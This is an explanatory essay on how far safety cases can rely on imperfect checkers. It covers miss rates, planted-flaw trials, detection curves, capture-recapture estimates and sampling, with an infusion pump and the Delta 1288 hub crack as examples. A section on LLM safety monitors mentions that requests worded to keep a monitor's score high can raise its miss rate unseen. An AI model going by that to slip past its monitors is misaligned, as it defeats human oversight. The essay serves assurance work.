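# Accepting imperfect checkers in safety cases and stating what they miss

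## What a safety case asks of a checker

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Whoever wants to run the system usually has to produce it, and a regulator, customer or internal approver reads it before approving the system. The best-known definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence and is repeated in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online safety manual. It describes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the system's safety in one application and one environment.

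Much of that evidence comes from people and tools that look for flaws, such as inspectors, reviewers, test suites and, lately, AI models. Everyone involved knows that none of them finds every flaw, so an approver has to decide how much to rely on each check.

Safety cases grew out of accidents, many of them British. According to *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015), the UK nuclear industry began writing them for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and the law required them from 1965. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade, though that figure doesn't separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes. The reform was meant to make the people who create a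 risk explain why it is under control, whereas older rules had given them specific requirements to meet. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists rail, automotive, nuclear, air, medical, oil and gas, and defence among the industries that now use them.

AI developers came to safety cases late. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. The same month, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified independent verification of safety claims as a gap in AI regulation.

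### Claims, argument and evidence

Rushby divides a safety case into three parts. The claim states the property that matters. The evidence is facts about how the system was designed and built and how it behaves. The argument explains why this evidence is enough for that claim. The point of a safety case is to write the argument down, whereas ordinary standards mostly list the evidence and leave the argument unstated.

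A safety case for an infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a hospital patient's vein at a set rate, might make the top claim that the pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose on a hospital ward. (The US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of these pumps for a safety case, but the details here are made up.) The argument is that an overdose can happen if the nurse enters the wrong rate, the software turns the right rate into the wrong motor speed, or the motor keeps running after a command to stop, and that the pump guards against each of these. A smaller claim about each guard has its own evidence: a trial with nurses for the first, a code review and test results for the second, and a bench test of the stop circuit for the third.

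The three smaller claims establish the big one only if there is no fourth way to overdose. The pump does have a fourth way, because if the drug bag hangs high enough above the patient and the line is left open, gravity pulls the drug through even with the motor stopped. Rushby describes the same difficulty in a system argued to be safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. That argument holds only if the system has no other mode. In their argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) justify such steps with a "side claim", though they admit that they often omit it from outlines for brevity.

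### Two jobs for one reviewer

Suppose the pump's maker sends the design and the safety argument to a reviewer before approval. The reviewer, which may be an engineer or an AI model, reads every step and lists the flaws it sees. The maker repairs them and resubmits the design and argument. This repeats until the reviewer returns a clean report, meaning one that lists no flaws, and the maker files it in the safety case.

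By then the reviewer has removed flaws from the pump and its argument, and the reviewer's clean report now serves as evidence that none remain. Software testing researchers have long distinguished these two jobs. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, call finding bugs the obvious role of testing and evaluating reliability the less obvious one. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, treat them as different activities. They distinguish "debug testing", which looks for failures, from "operational testing", which runs a program on the same mix of inputs it will meet in use and observes what fails.

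A reviewer that misses some flaws can still be very good at the first job. If it finds four flaws in five and the repairs work, the pump is better off even if nobody knows what the fifth flaw was. Frankl and colleagues show that, in software, a method that finds many faults can leave a program less reliable than a method that finds few, if the many would rarely have caused a failure and the few would have caused one often. Their result concerns which flaws a checker finds, and the ones it does find are still worth fixing.

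The second job is much harder, because the claim is now about the flaws the reviewer did not report. If a reviewer misses one flaw in five, a design with exactly one flaw will get a clean report one time in five. Worse, every approved system has a clean report. Bertolino and Strigini point out that when a test of highly critical software finds a fault, the developers fix it and start testing again, so the last session before release always finds nothing. Since this is true of good and bad programs alike, they ask whether the faults are absent or the testing is ineffective.

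A clean report can't by itself show that a program is probably free of faults. Bertolino and Strigini refine an argument from earlier work on testing: if this program were faulty, it would very probably have failed these tests; it passed; so it is probably not faulty. The argument holds only if the tests were very likely to fail a faulty program, and the evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than their result.

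Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find the weak version of this argument in recent safety cases for frontier AI, which count a system as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at deployment. They reply that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that not crashing in tests is only one part of the case. Their main complaint is that these safety cases neglect the rest of a system's life, but their criticism applies just as well to the pump. If the maker's case rests mostly on the reviewer finding no problems, it is about as strong as the reviewer's ability to find them.

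### Hits, misses and false alarms

To measure that ability, somebody has to know the right answers in advance. Say the maker gives the reviewer 200 steps of design and argument, and engineers have planted one flaw in each of 60 of them. The next section covers how to run such a trial properly. The reviewer's results are as follows, and all figures here are invented.

| | Reviewer reports a flaw | Reviewer reports nothing |
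|---|---|---|
| Flaw present (60 steps) | 48 hits | 12 misses |
| No flaw present (140 steps) | 0 false alarms | 140 correct passes |

Recall is the share of the flaws present that the reviewer reports:

recall = hits / (hits + misses) = 48 / 60 = 0.80

Engineers who inspect structures call recall the probability of detection. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 12 / 60 or 0.20. The false alarm rate is the fraction of sound steps that the checker reports as flawed, here 0 / 140. A clean report means that the left-hand column is empty. The approver of a real pump sees only which column each step is in, so they cannot tell the 12 flawed steps in the right-hand column from the 140 sound ones.

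The reviewer got 188 of 200 steps right, an accuracy of 94%. Bloomfield and colleagues show why accuracy is a poor guide. If only 1% of cases have the property of interest, a classifier that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero.

Recall also has a loophole, since a reviewer that flags every step has a recall of one. A threshold determines where a reviewer falls between the two extremes. An AI classifier typically gives each item a score between 0 and 1 and reports those above some cut-off. Human reviewers also have a threshold, which is how doubtful a step has to look before they report it and start an argument with the designer, but nobody can observe it directly. With a lower threshold, the reviewer in the example might score 54 hits, 6 misses, 21 false alarms and 119 correct passes. The miss rate has halved to 10%, but the false alarm rate has risen from zero to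 15%, and 21 of the 75 reports the engineers receive waste their time. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do and how many false alarms the engineers will tolerate.

This is why Bloomfield and colleagues insist that a claim in a safety case concerns a classifier at one particular threshold, not the average over all possible thresholds. A maker could measure the reviewer at the low setting, hear complaints about false alarms, and quietly raise the setting for everyday use. The 10% in the safety case would then no longer describe the checker in use. From here on, the pump's reviewer stays at the stricter setting, with its 48 hits and no false alarms.

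A miss rate also needs a class of flaws and a setting. The 12 misses may be spread across all kinds of flaws. Or engineers may have planted 12 unstated assumptions, and the reviewer missed all of them and caught every other flaw. Its miss rate would then be 100% for assumptions and 0% for everything else, and 20% would describe neither. Vision systems are uneven in the same way. In work that Bloomfield and colleagues summarise, object detectors missed more small objects than large ones, and more partly hidden objects than objects in plain view. Bertolino and Strigini include the setting in their definition of coverage. They call whatever decides whether a test went right an "oracle", and define its coverage as the probability that it rejects a test it should reject, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The same oracle has a different coverage when the distribution changes. "This reviewer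 misses 20%" therefore means that it misses 20% of flaws of particular kinds, in particular kinds of documents, at a particular threshold.

### Cracks, missing safeguards and bad arguments

The word "flaw" has so far covered three kinds of problem. A cracked gear in the pump, or a wrong sign in the code that sets the motor speed, is a flaw in the product, because the pump differs from what its designers intended. The lack of a valve to stop the drug flowing under gravity is a flaw in the design, because a pump built exactly to the drawings would still be dangerous. A safety argument that lists three ways to overdose a patient when there are four has a flaw in its reasoning. Flaws in reasoning also include unstated assumptions and steps that don't follow.

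Design flaws can matter more than the attention paid to bugs would suggest. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced some serious airplane incidents to faulty requirements for what the software should do, but none to faulty software. He also recalls a milder near miss from the Space Shuttle. A proposed method for choosing which thrusters to fire called for three nested loops, and the requirements had been under review for many months before somebody realised that the Shuttle's old computers could not run the loops in the few milliseconds available. Checking code against the requirements would not have exposed this problem, because the requirements themselves were wrong.

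Rushby found an example of a reasoning flaw by accident while reconstructing the argument implicit in the guidelines for aircraft software. One step needed evidence that the software requirements contain nothing beyond what the wider system requires. The guidelines have an objective whose title fits, but the text beneath it suggests a check in the opposite direction, that the software requirements include everything the system requires. An assessor could mark that objective as met in good faith and the step would still fail. Rushby was illustrating a method, not trying to criticise the guidelines, and he credits the discovery simply to writing the argument out.

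A bad argument does not directly injure anyone. If a case omits gravity but the pump has the valve, the argument is wrong and the pump is still safe. But the approver cannot tell this pump from one without the valve. The minimum evidence listed in ASEMS includes showing both that a project has met its safety requirements and that those requirements were the right ones.

The three kinds differ clearly in how well their faults can be counted. An engineer can cut up a gear and count the cracks. Counting is already less reliable for code. Frankl and colleagues argue that "a fault" is not an objective feature of a program, because people identify the fault by the change that made the failure go away, and many other changes would have done so too. This hardly matters for a mistyped symbol. But when something has been left out, reasonable programmers disagree about the fix, and two teams debugging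 the same program may well find different sets of faults.

Many design flaws are omissions. The pump with no valve could be counted as having one flaw or three, since it also lacks an alarm for flow with the motor stopped and a warning in the manual to clamp the line. The choice changes the denominator of recall. If the reviewer asks for the alarm but never mentions the valve, someone also has to decide whether that counts as a hit.

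Flaws in reasoning are even harder to count. A step in a safety argument strongly supports its claim but almost never proves it, and Rushby notes that there is no generally accepted way to grade the strength of that support. Nearly every step therefore has some gap, and the reviewer has to judge which gaps are wide enough to report. Two competent people can disagree about whether the same report is a hit or a false alarm. Some of those gaps remain in the finished case as residual doubts, which the approver knowingly accepts. There is also no natural way to count assumptions, and an omitted hazard isn't on any page, so whoever runs the trial has to assign it to the step that should have mentioned it. There is nothing to cut open afterwards to find the hazards that nobody listed, which come to light when somebody thinks of them or when they happen. The 60 in the table is a firm number only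 because the engineers kept a list of what they put in, and the design of a real pump doesn't come with such a list.

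## Measuring the miss rate with planted flaws

Engineers measure what aircraft and reactor inspections miss by running them on parts whose cracks someone else has already mapped. According to the US Department of Defense's handbook for planning such trials, *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), the aim is to learn the largest crack the inspection can miss, not the smallest it can find. An inspector who spots a hairline crack may still overlook a much longer one, which is more likely to break the part.

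### A trial with known cracks

Fluorescent penetrant inspection is a common way to find surface cracks. A technician soaks a metal part in fluorescent dye, rinses it, and dusts it with a powder that draws the remaining dye out of any crack. An inspector then looks for glowing lines under ultraviolet light. Suppose an airline wants to know which cracks its inspectors find this way.

The airline starts with the specimens, which should match the real parts in shape, alloy and surface finish, and have cracks like those that grow in service. The wrong kind of crack can make a trial "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy". Crack sizes should cover the range over which detection goes from rare to nearly certain, because a crack that everybody or nobody finds adds little information. Trials tend to include too many large cracks because small ones are hard to make.

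For an inspection that gives only a yes or no, the Department of Defense recommends testing on at least 60 cracked sites and at least three times as many sound ones. The sound sites discourage guessing and let the organisers count false alarms. The pump trial's 60 flawed steps just meet the first minimum, but its 140 sound steps fall short of the 180 needed to meet the second.

The inspectors should be a random sample of the people who do the job, working to their everyday instructions and threshold. A trial that uses only the best inspector is invalid. The inspectors must not know where the cracks are, or have handled the specimens often enough to remember them. In the open part of PARENT, a series of weld-inspection trials reported by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, teams had information about the true state of the test blocks, so the analysts did not try to measure detection from those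 results.

Each site ends up as a hit or a miss. The misses cluster among the small cracks and the hits among the large ones, with a mixed stretch in between. Logistic regression turns this record into a curve by assuming that the probability of detecting a crack of size a is

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁a))

Here b₁ sets how steeply detection rises with size, and b₀ shifts the curve left or right. Any choice of b₀ and b₁ gives a probability for each hit and each miss in the data. The product of these is the probability of all the observed results, and a computer searches for the pair that makes it largest.

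If the best fit is b₀ = −4 and b₁ = 2 per millimetre (invented figures), the inspection finds half of all 2 mm cracks. It finds 90% of 3.1 mm cracks, because b₀ + b₁a equals ln 9, or about 2.2, at that size. Engineers call this size a90.

Because a90 is a best estimate, it is too small about half the time. To be safer, the analyst considers all the curves that fit the data nearly as well and takes the largest size at which any of them reaches 90%. Engineers call this size a90/95, and in this example it might be 3.7 mm. If many airlines ran similar trials, a90/95 would exceed the true a90 in 95% of them. The calculation now has its own standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023).

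Designers routinely use a90/95, but inspections can still miss cracks above that size. At 3.7 mm the inspection may miss one crack in ten, and the curve does not show how many cracks of that size the fleet has.

### How many flaws are enough

A cheaper trial uses cracks of a single size and needs no curve. If an inspector's true recall at that size is exactly 0.9, the chance of finding all n cracks is 0.9^n, which is 0.052 for 28 cracks and 0.047 for 29. An inspector with recall no better than 0.9 would therefore find all 29 less than 5% of the time, and 29 is the smallest number for which this is true. So 29 detections in 29 trials support a claim of at least 90% recall with 95% confidence. If the inspector misses one crack, the same claim requires 45 detections in 46 trials.

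The rule protects passengers much better than it protects inspectors. An inspector who finds 95% of such cracks has only a 23% chance of a perfect score (0.95^29), so most inspectors this good fail. That creates pressure to allow retakes, which weaken the protection. An inspector who finds exactly 90% of the cracks and may try five times has a 21% chance of passing at least once. An approver therefore needs to see every attempt, including the failures.

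The same reasoning gives a bound on the miss rate after any perfect score. If the true miss rate is p, a checker gets through n flaws without a miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 29 flaws this gives 10.3%, compared with an exact value of 9.8%. To support a claimed miss rate below 1%, a checker has to find about 300 planted flaws in a row, or about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. The rule works for false alarms too. The pump's reviewer raised none on 140 sound steps, so its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.1%.

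Few organisations can afford to make 300 cracked specimens. Aalto University reduced the cost in a trial of ultrasonic weld inspection by planting flaws in the data instead of the metal. The organisers scanned one mock-up weld, removed the flaw signals to leave a clean recording, then put signals back in, some of them modified, to produce enough files for the statistics. Participants download the files and send in their findings, so the trial tests how well they read a scan but not how well they make one.

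This arithmetic treats each flaw as an independent test. A reviewer that notices one wrong sign in the pump's code will probably check the other signs, so ten planted sign errors may provide little more evidence than one. Catching three thousand near-copies of the same flaw wouldn't support a claimed miss rate of 0.1% for other kinds of flaw.

### Planted bugs

Software engineers can run larger trials, because copying a program and damaging the copy takes little effort. In the manual version, someone adds realistic bugs to a copy, lists them, and counts how many the tests or reviewers find. Mutation analysis automates this. A tool makes hundreds of copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as turning a plus into a minus, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", or deleting a line. The tool then runs the test suite on every mutant. If a test that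 passed on the original fails on a mutant, the suite has "killed" that mutant.

Suppose the tool makes 500 mutants of the code that sets the pump's motor speed, and the tests kill 430. The recall appears to be 430/500, or 0.86, but some mutants aren't faulty. If a loop counts up from zero in ones and continues while the counter is less than 10, changing the condition to "not equal to 10" doesn't change what the program does. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, and no tool can detect all of them, so a person has to go through the survivors. If 20 of the 70 survivors are equivalent, the recall becomes 430/480, or 0.90.

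The score measures recall for small slips. To treat it as recall for real bugs, an engineer has to assume that programmers mostly write code that is nearly right, and that tests good enough to catch small slips will also catch larger mistakes. Both assumptions are reasonable for a wrong sign but much weaker when something is missing. A tool can delete a line that checks for air in the tube, but it can't produce the case where nobody thought of air. The score also gives a mutant that fails on every input the same weight as one that fails on one input in a million, the same problem Frankl and colleagues found with counting faults.

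### The pump reviewer's 60 flaws

The pump's maker can use most of this in its trial. The engineers don't tell the reviewer how many flaws they planted, and they set the scoring rules in advance. For example, asking for an alarm doesn't count as finding the missing valve. Researchers have tested peer reviewers in much the same way, by planting errors in manuscripts.

The reviewer found 48 of the 60 flaws, a recall of 0.80. A different 60 flaws from the same source would have given a slightly different recall. The one-sided 95% lower bound, from the exact binomial method, is about 0.70, because a reviewer with a true recall of 0.70 would still find 48 or more about one time in twenty. A cautious approver would therefore allow for a miss rate of up to 30%, rather than the measured 20%.

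That range covers only sampling error. It assumes that the planted flaws have the same mix of kinds as the real ones, which matters because the reviewer's results differ sharply between kinds.

| | Planted | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 12 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Other errors | 48 | 44 | 0.92 |
| All flaws | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |

Omissions made up a fifth of the planted flaws. If they make up a share w of the real ones, the recall to expect is

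recall = w × 4/12 + (1 − w) × 44/48

This gives 0.80 again when w is one fifth, but 0.625 when w is one half, so the reviewer would then miss more than a third of the flaws. The 0.625 figure is below the supposedly cautious bound of 0.70, although the reviewer has not changed. A larger trial with the same mix would have narrowed the range around 0.80 but would not have reduced this error.

The 0.625 is also uncertain, because it depends on a recall for omissions that was measured on only 12 of them. The one-sided lower bound on 4 out of 12 is about 0.12, and using that instead of 0.33 would reduce the overall recall to about 0.52. If the maker suspects that omissions matter, its next trial should include far more of them.

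Somebody also has to estimate w, and the obvious source is the maker's records of past flaws. Those records contain only the flaws that somebody found, so if earlier reviewers were as bad at catching omissions as this one, omissions will look rarer than they are. It is safer to report recall for each class separately and state which mix of classes the total assumes.

Planted omissions may also be easier to find than real ones. The engineers can remove only hazards they know about, and a reviewer trained on similar designs probably knows about them too.

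### Choosing a threshold for an AI monitor

The trials above fix a threshold and measure the resulting miss rate. If an AI monitor scores each output, its developer can instead choose an acceptable miss rate and derive the threshold from it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this for monitors that follow a language model's answer as the model writes it. The monitor scores the safety of the answer so far, usually with a second model, and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. The paper's main experiments limit false alarms, but the method can also limit missed detections.

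Suppose a developer has 100 answers known to be unsafe, and wants the monitor to miss no more than 10% of unsafe answers in use. Raising the threshold gives more alarms and fewer misses. The developer tries thresholds on the 100 answers and picks the lowest one that satisfies

(misses + 1) / (100 + 1) ≤ 0.10

which allows nine misses. The extra one on top treats the next unsafe answer, which the monitor has yet to see, as though it were a miss.

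This guarantee holds on average. If many developers each collected 100 answers and followed the rule, the average miss rate of their monitors would be at most 10%, but an unlucky developer could end up with 13%. A developer who wants 95% confidence about one monitor needs a stricter rule, which requires the upper confidence bound on its miss rate to be at most 10%. With an exact binomial bound, that allows at most four misses in the 100 answers. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the stricter kind of rule when a single failure would do serious harm and there is enough data.

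Both guarantees assume that the calibration answers and the later ones are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. The assumption fails if users ask about new subjects, the developer updates the model, or somebody learns to word a harmful request so that the score stays high. The miss rate then changes while the threshold stays the same, and the monitor's output doesn't show the change.

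The guarantee also depends on the labels. In one experiment on mathematics problems, a separate AI model decided which answers were wrong by comparing them with known solutions, but harmful advice rarely comes with a known solution. If the people or models doing the labelling overlook a subtle kind of harm, they will label it safe in the calibration set and the guarantee won't cover it. The 10% bound is also an average, so a monitor could miss every example of a rare kind of unsafe answer and still stay within it.

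The better the score, the fewer false alarms the developer has to accept for a given miss rate. At a false alarm rate of around 30%, monitors that used a model trained to check mathematical steps caught more than 90% of the wrong answers, while monitors that used the writing model's own confidence in its words caught about half. The confidence-based monitors would have to interrupt many more correct answers to reach the same miss rate.

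### Where trials mislead

Some of the largest detection trials were round robins on ultrasonic inspection of reactor steel, in which many teams examined the same specimens in turn. In the first, PISC I (Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components), standard procedures performed rather poorly on thick welded plates, though overlapping flaws made the results hard to interpret. Crutzen's *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test* describes a much bigger sequel, in which 50 teams from 15 countries inspected four steel assemblies over two and a half years. The assemblies held 120 flaws, mostly imitations of damage that arises in service. The organisers later cut the assemblies open to establish what they actually contained.

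An ultrasonic inspector sends sound into the steel and reports any echo above a set fraction of a reference echo. Inspections that followed the American engineering code found more flaws when that fraction was 20% than when it was 50%, and correctly rejected more of the serious ones. The lower setting gives inspectors many more echoes to follow up, so Crutzen suggests that some plants might have to use it only in the regions that matter most to the vessel's strength.

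Results also depended strongly on the kind of flaw. Smooth cracks with sharp edges, such as metal fatigue produces, were the hardest to find. Rough cracks, pores and trapped slag were easier. Yet the standard blocks inspectors used to set up their equipment contained rounded flaws like the pores. Crutzen concludes that such a block is fine for adjusting the equipment, but that finding the flaws in it gives no assurance that a procedure will find a fatigue crack.

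A few procedures that combined several techniques had nearly perfect scores, but most of them took weeks of data handling by highly qualified scientists, and few power stations could buy such inspections. The teams also worked mainly in laboratories, and many moved the probes by hand, whereas reactor inspections typically use automatic scanners. Most of the flaws were artificial, though the smooth artificial cracks returned echoes similar enough to those from real fatigue cracks to be a fair test. *Final results NESC III non destructive testing blind round robin trials*, an account of a later European trial, judges the performance in the PISC trials poorly matched to the needs of engineers who calculate whether a structure will hold.

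The organisers' list of flaws can be wrong. *Appendix E for DTPH56 07 T000002 Final Report*, from the US pipeline safety regulator PHMSA, compares the makers' specifications for a weld inspection trial with what engineers found when they cut the welds open. They found 108 natural crack-like flaws, as many as there were planted flaws. The makers had specified 90 planted flaws with no tilt or skew, but only 60 came out that way. Without the cutting, reporting a natural flaw would have counted as a false alarm and missing it as a correct pass.

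The pump trial has the same weakness, and nobody can cut open an argument to check for hidden flaws. Its 140 "sound" steps are those where the engineers planted no flaws and noticed none. The reviewer reported none there either. The table would look the same whether these steps were sound or contained flaws that both the engineers and the reviewer missed.

People behave differently in trials, too, though researchers have found it hard to measure the difference. Pond, Donohoo and Harris (1998), in *An Evaluation of Human Factors Research for Ultrasonic Inservice Inspection*, cite a report that nuclear plant inspectors often do well in training and badly in the field. They also review a study from the third PISC programme that tried to reproduce field conditions in a laboratory. Inspectors worked eight-hour days in quiet rooms at 18 to 23°C, and then 12-hour days at 25 to 27°C with a recording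 of industrial noise. The heat had minimal effects.

Pond and colleagues don't find this reassuring. Real inspections often take place above 32°C, in protective clothing and masks, and other research suggests that attention starts to suffer only at about that temperature. The study changed heat, noise and working hours together, so nobody could separate their effects. Its monitors also watched the inspectors continuously, which may have discouraged the informal breaks they would take at work. The review found better evidence that managers' attitudes and expectations affect how many errors inspectors make. A trial removes most of that influence, because everybody involved wants the inspector to find cracks and nobody is waiting to restart a power station. Pond and colleagues recommend that certification tests resemble field inspections in their social as well as physical conditions.

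A trial also changes what inspectors expect to see. In a trial designed to the Department of Defense's minimum, a quarter of the sites are cracked. An inspector in an airline workshop may go years without finding a crack in a particular part, so inspectors probably look harder in a trial than they do at work.

### Delta Flight 1288

On 6 July 1996, the fan hub of a Delta Air Lines MD-88's left engine broke apart during takeoff from Pensacola, Florida. The hub is the heavy titanium part that carries the large blades at the front of the engine. Debris entered the cabin and killed two passengers. *McDonnell Douglas MD-88*, an account of the accident by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists 137 passengers and five crew on board.

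The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, reported in *Uncontained Engine Failure Delta Air Lines Flight 1288 McDonnell Douglas MD-88, N927DA* that a fatigue crack had started to grow as soon as the hub entered service. It began in the wall of a hole about 13 mm wide and 75 mm deep. Fatigue can leave a fine line on the metal for each flight, and the investigators counted about 12,887 lines, roughly the number of flights the hub had made. A darker part of the crack's surface had about as many lines as the number of flights the hub had made by its last penetrant inspection, in October 1995. From this, the NTSB worked out that the crack ran 23 mm along the wall of the hole and 12 mm across the rear face of the hub on the day of that inspection.

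The official statement of probable cause, reproduced in the Aviation Safety Network accident database, calls this "a detectable fatigue crack". A detection curve measured on clean, dry specimens with cracks in plain view would very probably have given a probability close to one of finding it.

The hub may not have been dry. Penetrant dye is basically an oil, and water inside a crack keeps the dye out. Delta's workers dried parts by heating them in hot water and letting the surface water evaporate, and they judged by feel when a part was hot enough. A specialist from a supplier of the chemicals testified to the NTSB that this might dry a scratch but probably not a deep fatigue crack, and that deeper cracks were harder to dry. If he was right, drying became less reliable as cracks grew, but the logistic curve for such an inspection assumes that detection only improves with crack size.

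The crack was also hard to see. When investigators watched Delta repeat the process after the accident, the powder that draws out the dye didn't cover the full depth of the holes. The inspector who had examined the hub testified that it was very difficult to see into them. He described the work, which could take two hours for one hub, as tedious and monotonous. He couldn't recall ever finding a crack in a hub of this type, and Delta's representatives said nobody there had found one before the accident.

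The NTSB could not determine whether the cleaning and dye process had failed, the inspector had overlooked a visible crack, or both. The Department of Defense lets planners decide how far back in the process a trial should start, and a trial of people who read penetrant results may hold the application of the dye constant. Such a trial would have tested the inspector's ability to spot cracks but not the drying.

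Another inspection had missed the original damage at the factory. Volvo made the hub for the engine's manufacturer, Pratt & Whitney, and overheated the metal while drilling the hole. It then inspected the hub with an etching process that turns damaged titanium a different colour. The inspector noticed and recorded marks in the hole that later cracked, but they matched none of the six pictures of unacceptable defects that Pratt & Whitney had supplied, and Volvo passed the hub after further checks. Testing the inspectors on flaws copied from those pictures could have shown excellent recall, but it would not have shown how well they caught this kind of damage. Pratt & Whitney added four pictures after the accident.

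The NTSB recommended that inspection intervals for such parts be based on detection data and on the assumption that a crack may start growing on the first flight. The intervals should be short enough that if one inspection misses a crack, the part is inspected again before the crack can break it.

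## Estimating misses when the true number of flaws is unknown

A planted-flaw trial measures a checker against flaws that engineers thought of. The pump's maker also needs to know how many flaws the reviewer missed in the real design, and nobody has a list of those. The maker can estimate the number by giving the same design to a second reviewer, rechecking a random sample of what the first reviewer cleared, or waiting for flaws to surface in use. Each approach compares the checker with another source of findings, so a flaw that both miss is not counted.

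### Two reviewers and their overlap

Capture-recapture estimates the number of flaws in the same way that biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and fish again later. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

Suppose two reviewers read the pump's design separately. Reviewer A reports 20 flaws, reviewer B reports 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20, so B seems to find about half of whatever is there. If B's 15 flaws are half the total, the total is 30. In general, if A finds n₁ flaws, B finds n₂, and m are on both lists,

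estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws between them, so about 5 of the estimated 30 remain unseen. With counts this small, chance can change the estimate considerably. A rough 95% range for the total runs from 25, the number already found, to about 36.

The design has to stay the same for both reviews, so the maker can't repair the flaws A finds before B starts, and the reviewers can't confer. An engineer also has to decide which reports describe the same flaw. For the same flaw, A may write that the drug can flow with the motor stopped, and B that the pump lacks a valve. If the engineer fails to match two such pairs, the overlap drops from 10 to 8 and the estimate rises to 37.5. False alarms also raise the estimate, because they lengthen one list and rarely appear on both.

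The hardest condition to meet is that a flaw A finds is no more likely than any other to be one that B finds. Reviewers can break it without exchanging a word, simply because some flaws are easier to see than others. Suppose the pump has 20 easy flaws, of which each reviewer finds 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. On average the results would be:

| | Present | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Found by neither |
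|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 20 | 18 | 18 | 16.2 | 0.2 |
| Hard flaws | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| All flaws | 40 | 20 | 20 | 16.4 | 16.4 |

The formula gives 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24 flaws in total. The reviewers have found nearly 24 between them, so the maker would conclude that less than one remains, when 16 do.

Flaws that neither reviewer can notice do not affect the estimate. If the pump in the first example also had 12 unstated assumptions that both reviewers missed, the true total would be 42, but the lists would still have 20 and 15 flaws with 10 in common, so the estimate would still be 30. The estimate can also be too high. A software engineer and a nurse would probably look for different things, so their lists would overlap less than chance predicts. If the lists had no flaws in common, the formula would divide by zero.

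Software researchers took up capture-recapture in the early 1990s. They tested it by giving several inspectors the same document, applying the formulas to the inspectors' lists of defects, and comparing the estimates with the known number of defects. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than about four inspectors they were often much too low. But in simulations of two-person inspections, using the estimate to decide whether to inspect again worked better than never inspecting again. Those simulations included only as much dependence between inspectors as their programmers built in.

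A formula called the jackknife did well in the tests on real inspections. It allows for flaws that differ in difficulty. With k inspectors,

estimated total = flaws found + (flaws found by exactly one inspector) × (k − 1)/k

If four inspectors find 40 flaws between them, 12 of which are on only one list, the estimate is 40 + 12 × 3/4 = 49. A large number of flaws that only one person noticed suggests that there are others nobody noticed. The estimate helps with flaws that are hard to see, but not with invisible ones, which never appear on any list. The estimate for the two reviewers in the table is 27, still far short of 40.

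A high estimate of unseen flaws is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate near zero is weak evidence that none remain.

### Sampling what the checker cleared

A second reviewer would need a great deal of time to read a million items. Suppose a monitor screens 1,000,000 actions by AI agents and flags 20,000 of them. Investigators confirm 560 real problems among the flagged actions. The monitor's misses are among the 980,000 actions it cleared.

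The company draws a random 5% of the cleared items, which is 49,000, and has people examine them as carefully as if the monitor had flagged them. They find 7 real problems. Each item in the sample stands for 20, so

misses ≈ 7 / 0.05 = 140

recall ≈ 560 / (560 + 140) = 0.80

A different random 5% could easily have contained 4 problems, or 11. The usual 95% range for a count of 7 is 2.8 to 14.4, which corresponds to between 56 and 288 misses and a recall between 66% and 91%. The range is wide despite the large sample because precision depends on how many problems the sample contains. To halve the width, the company would need about four times as many problems, which would require a 20% sample, or 196,000 items. The 5% sample already raises the number of items to examine from 20,000 to 69,000.

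Even if the sample contained no problems, the monitor could still be missing some. By the rule of three used in planted-flaw trials, the average number of problems in samples of that size could be as high as 3, which would mean 60 misses in all and a recall of 90%.

These figures assume that the reviewers doing the second look catch every problem in the sample. If they catch only 70%, the sample contained about 10 problems rather than 7, the monitor missed about 200 in total, and the monitor's recall is 560/760, or 74%. Like Delta's inspector, these reviewers will hardly ever find anything, so 70% may be too high. The company can measure their recall by hiding known problems in the sample.

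The 74% is also correct only if investigators dismissed no real problems among the flagged items. If they too recognise only 70% of real problems, the 560 they confirmed came from about 800, and the monitor's recall is 800/1,000, back at 80%. But investigators then dismissed 240 of the real problems it flagged, so the process as a whole caught only 56%.

The company can sample some items more heavily than others. If the monitor scores each item, the company might examine 25% of those just below the threshold, where misses should be most common, and 2% of the rest. Each problem found in the first group then counts as 4, and each one found in the second counts as 50. The estimate will usually be more precise for the same amount of work. But this plan examines few of the problems that the monitor scores as perfectly safe, which are the ones the company knows least about.

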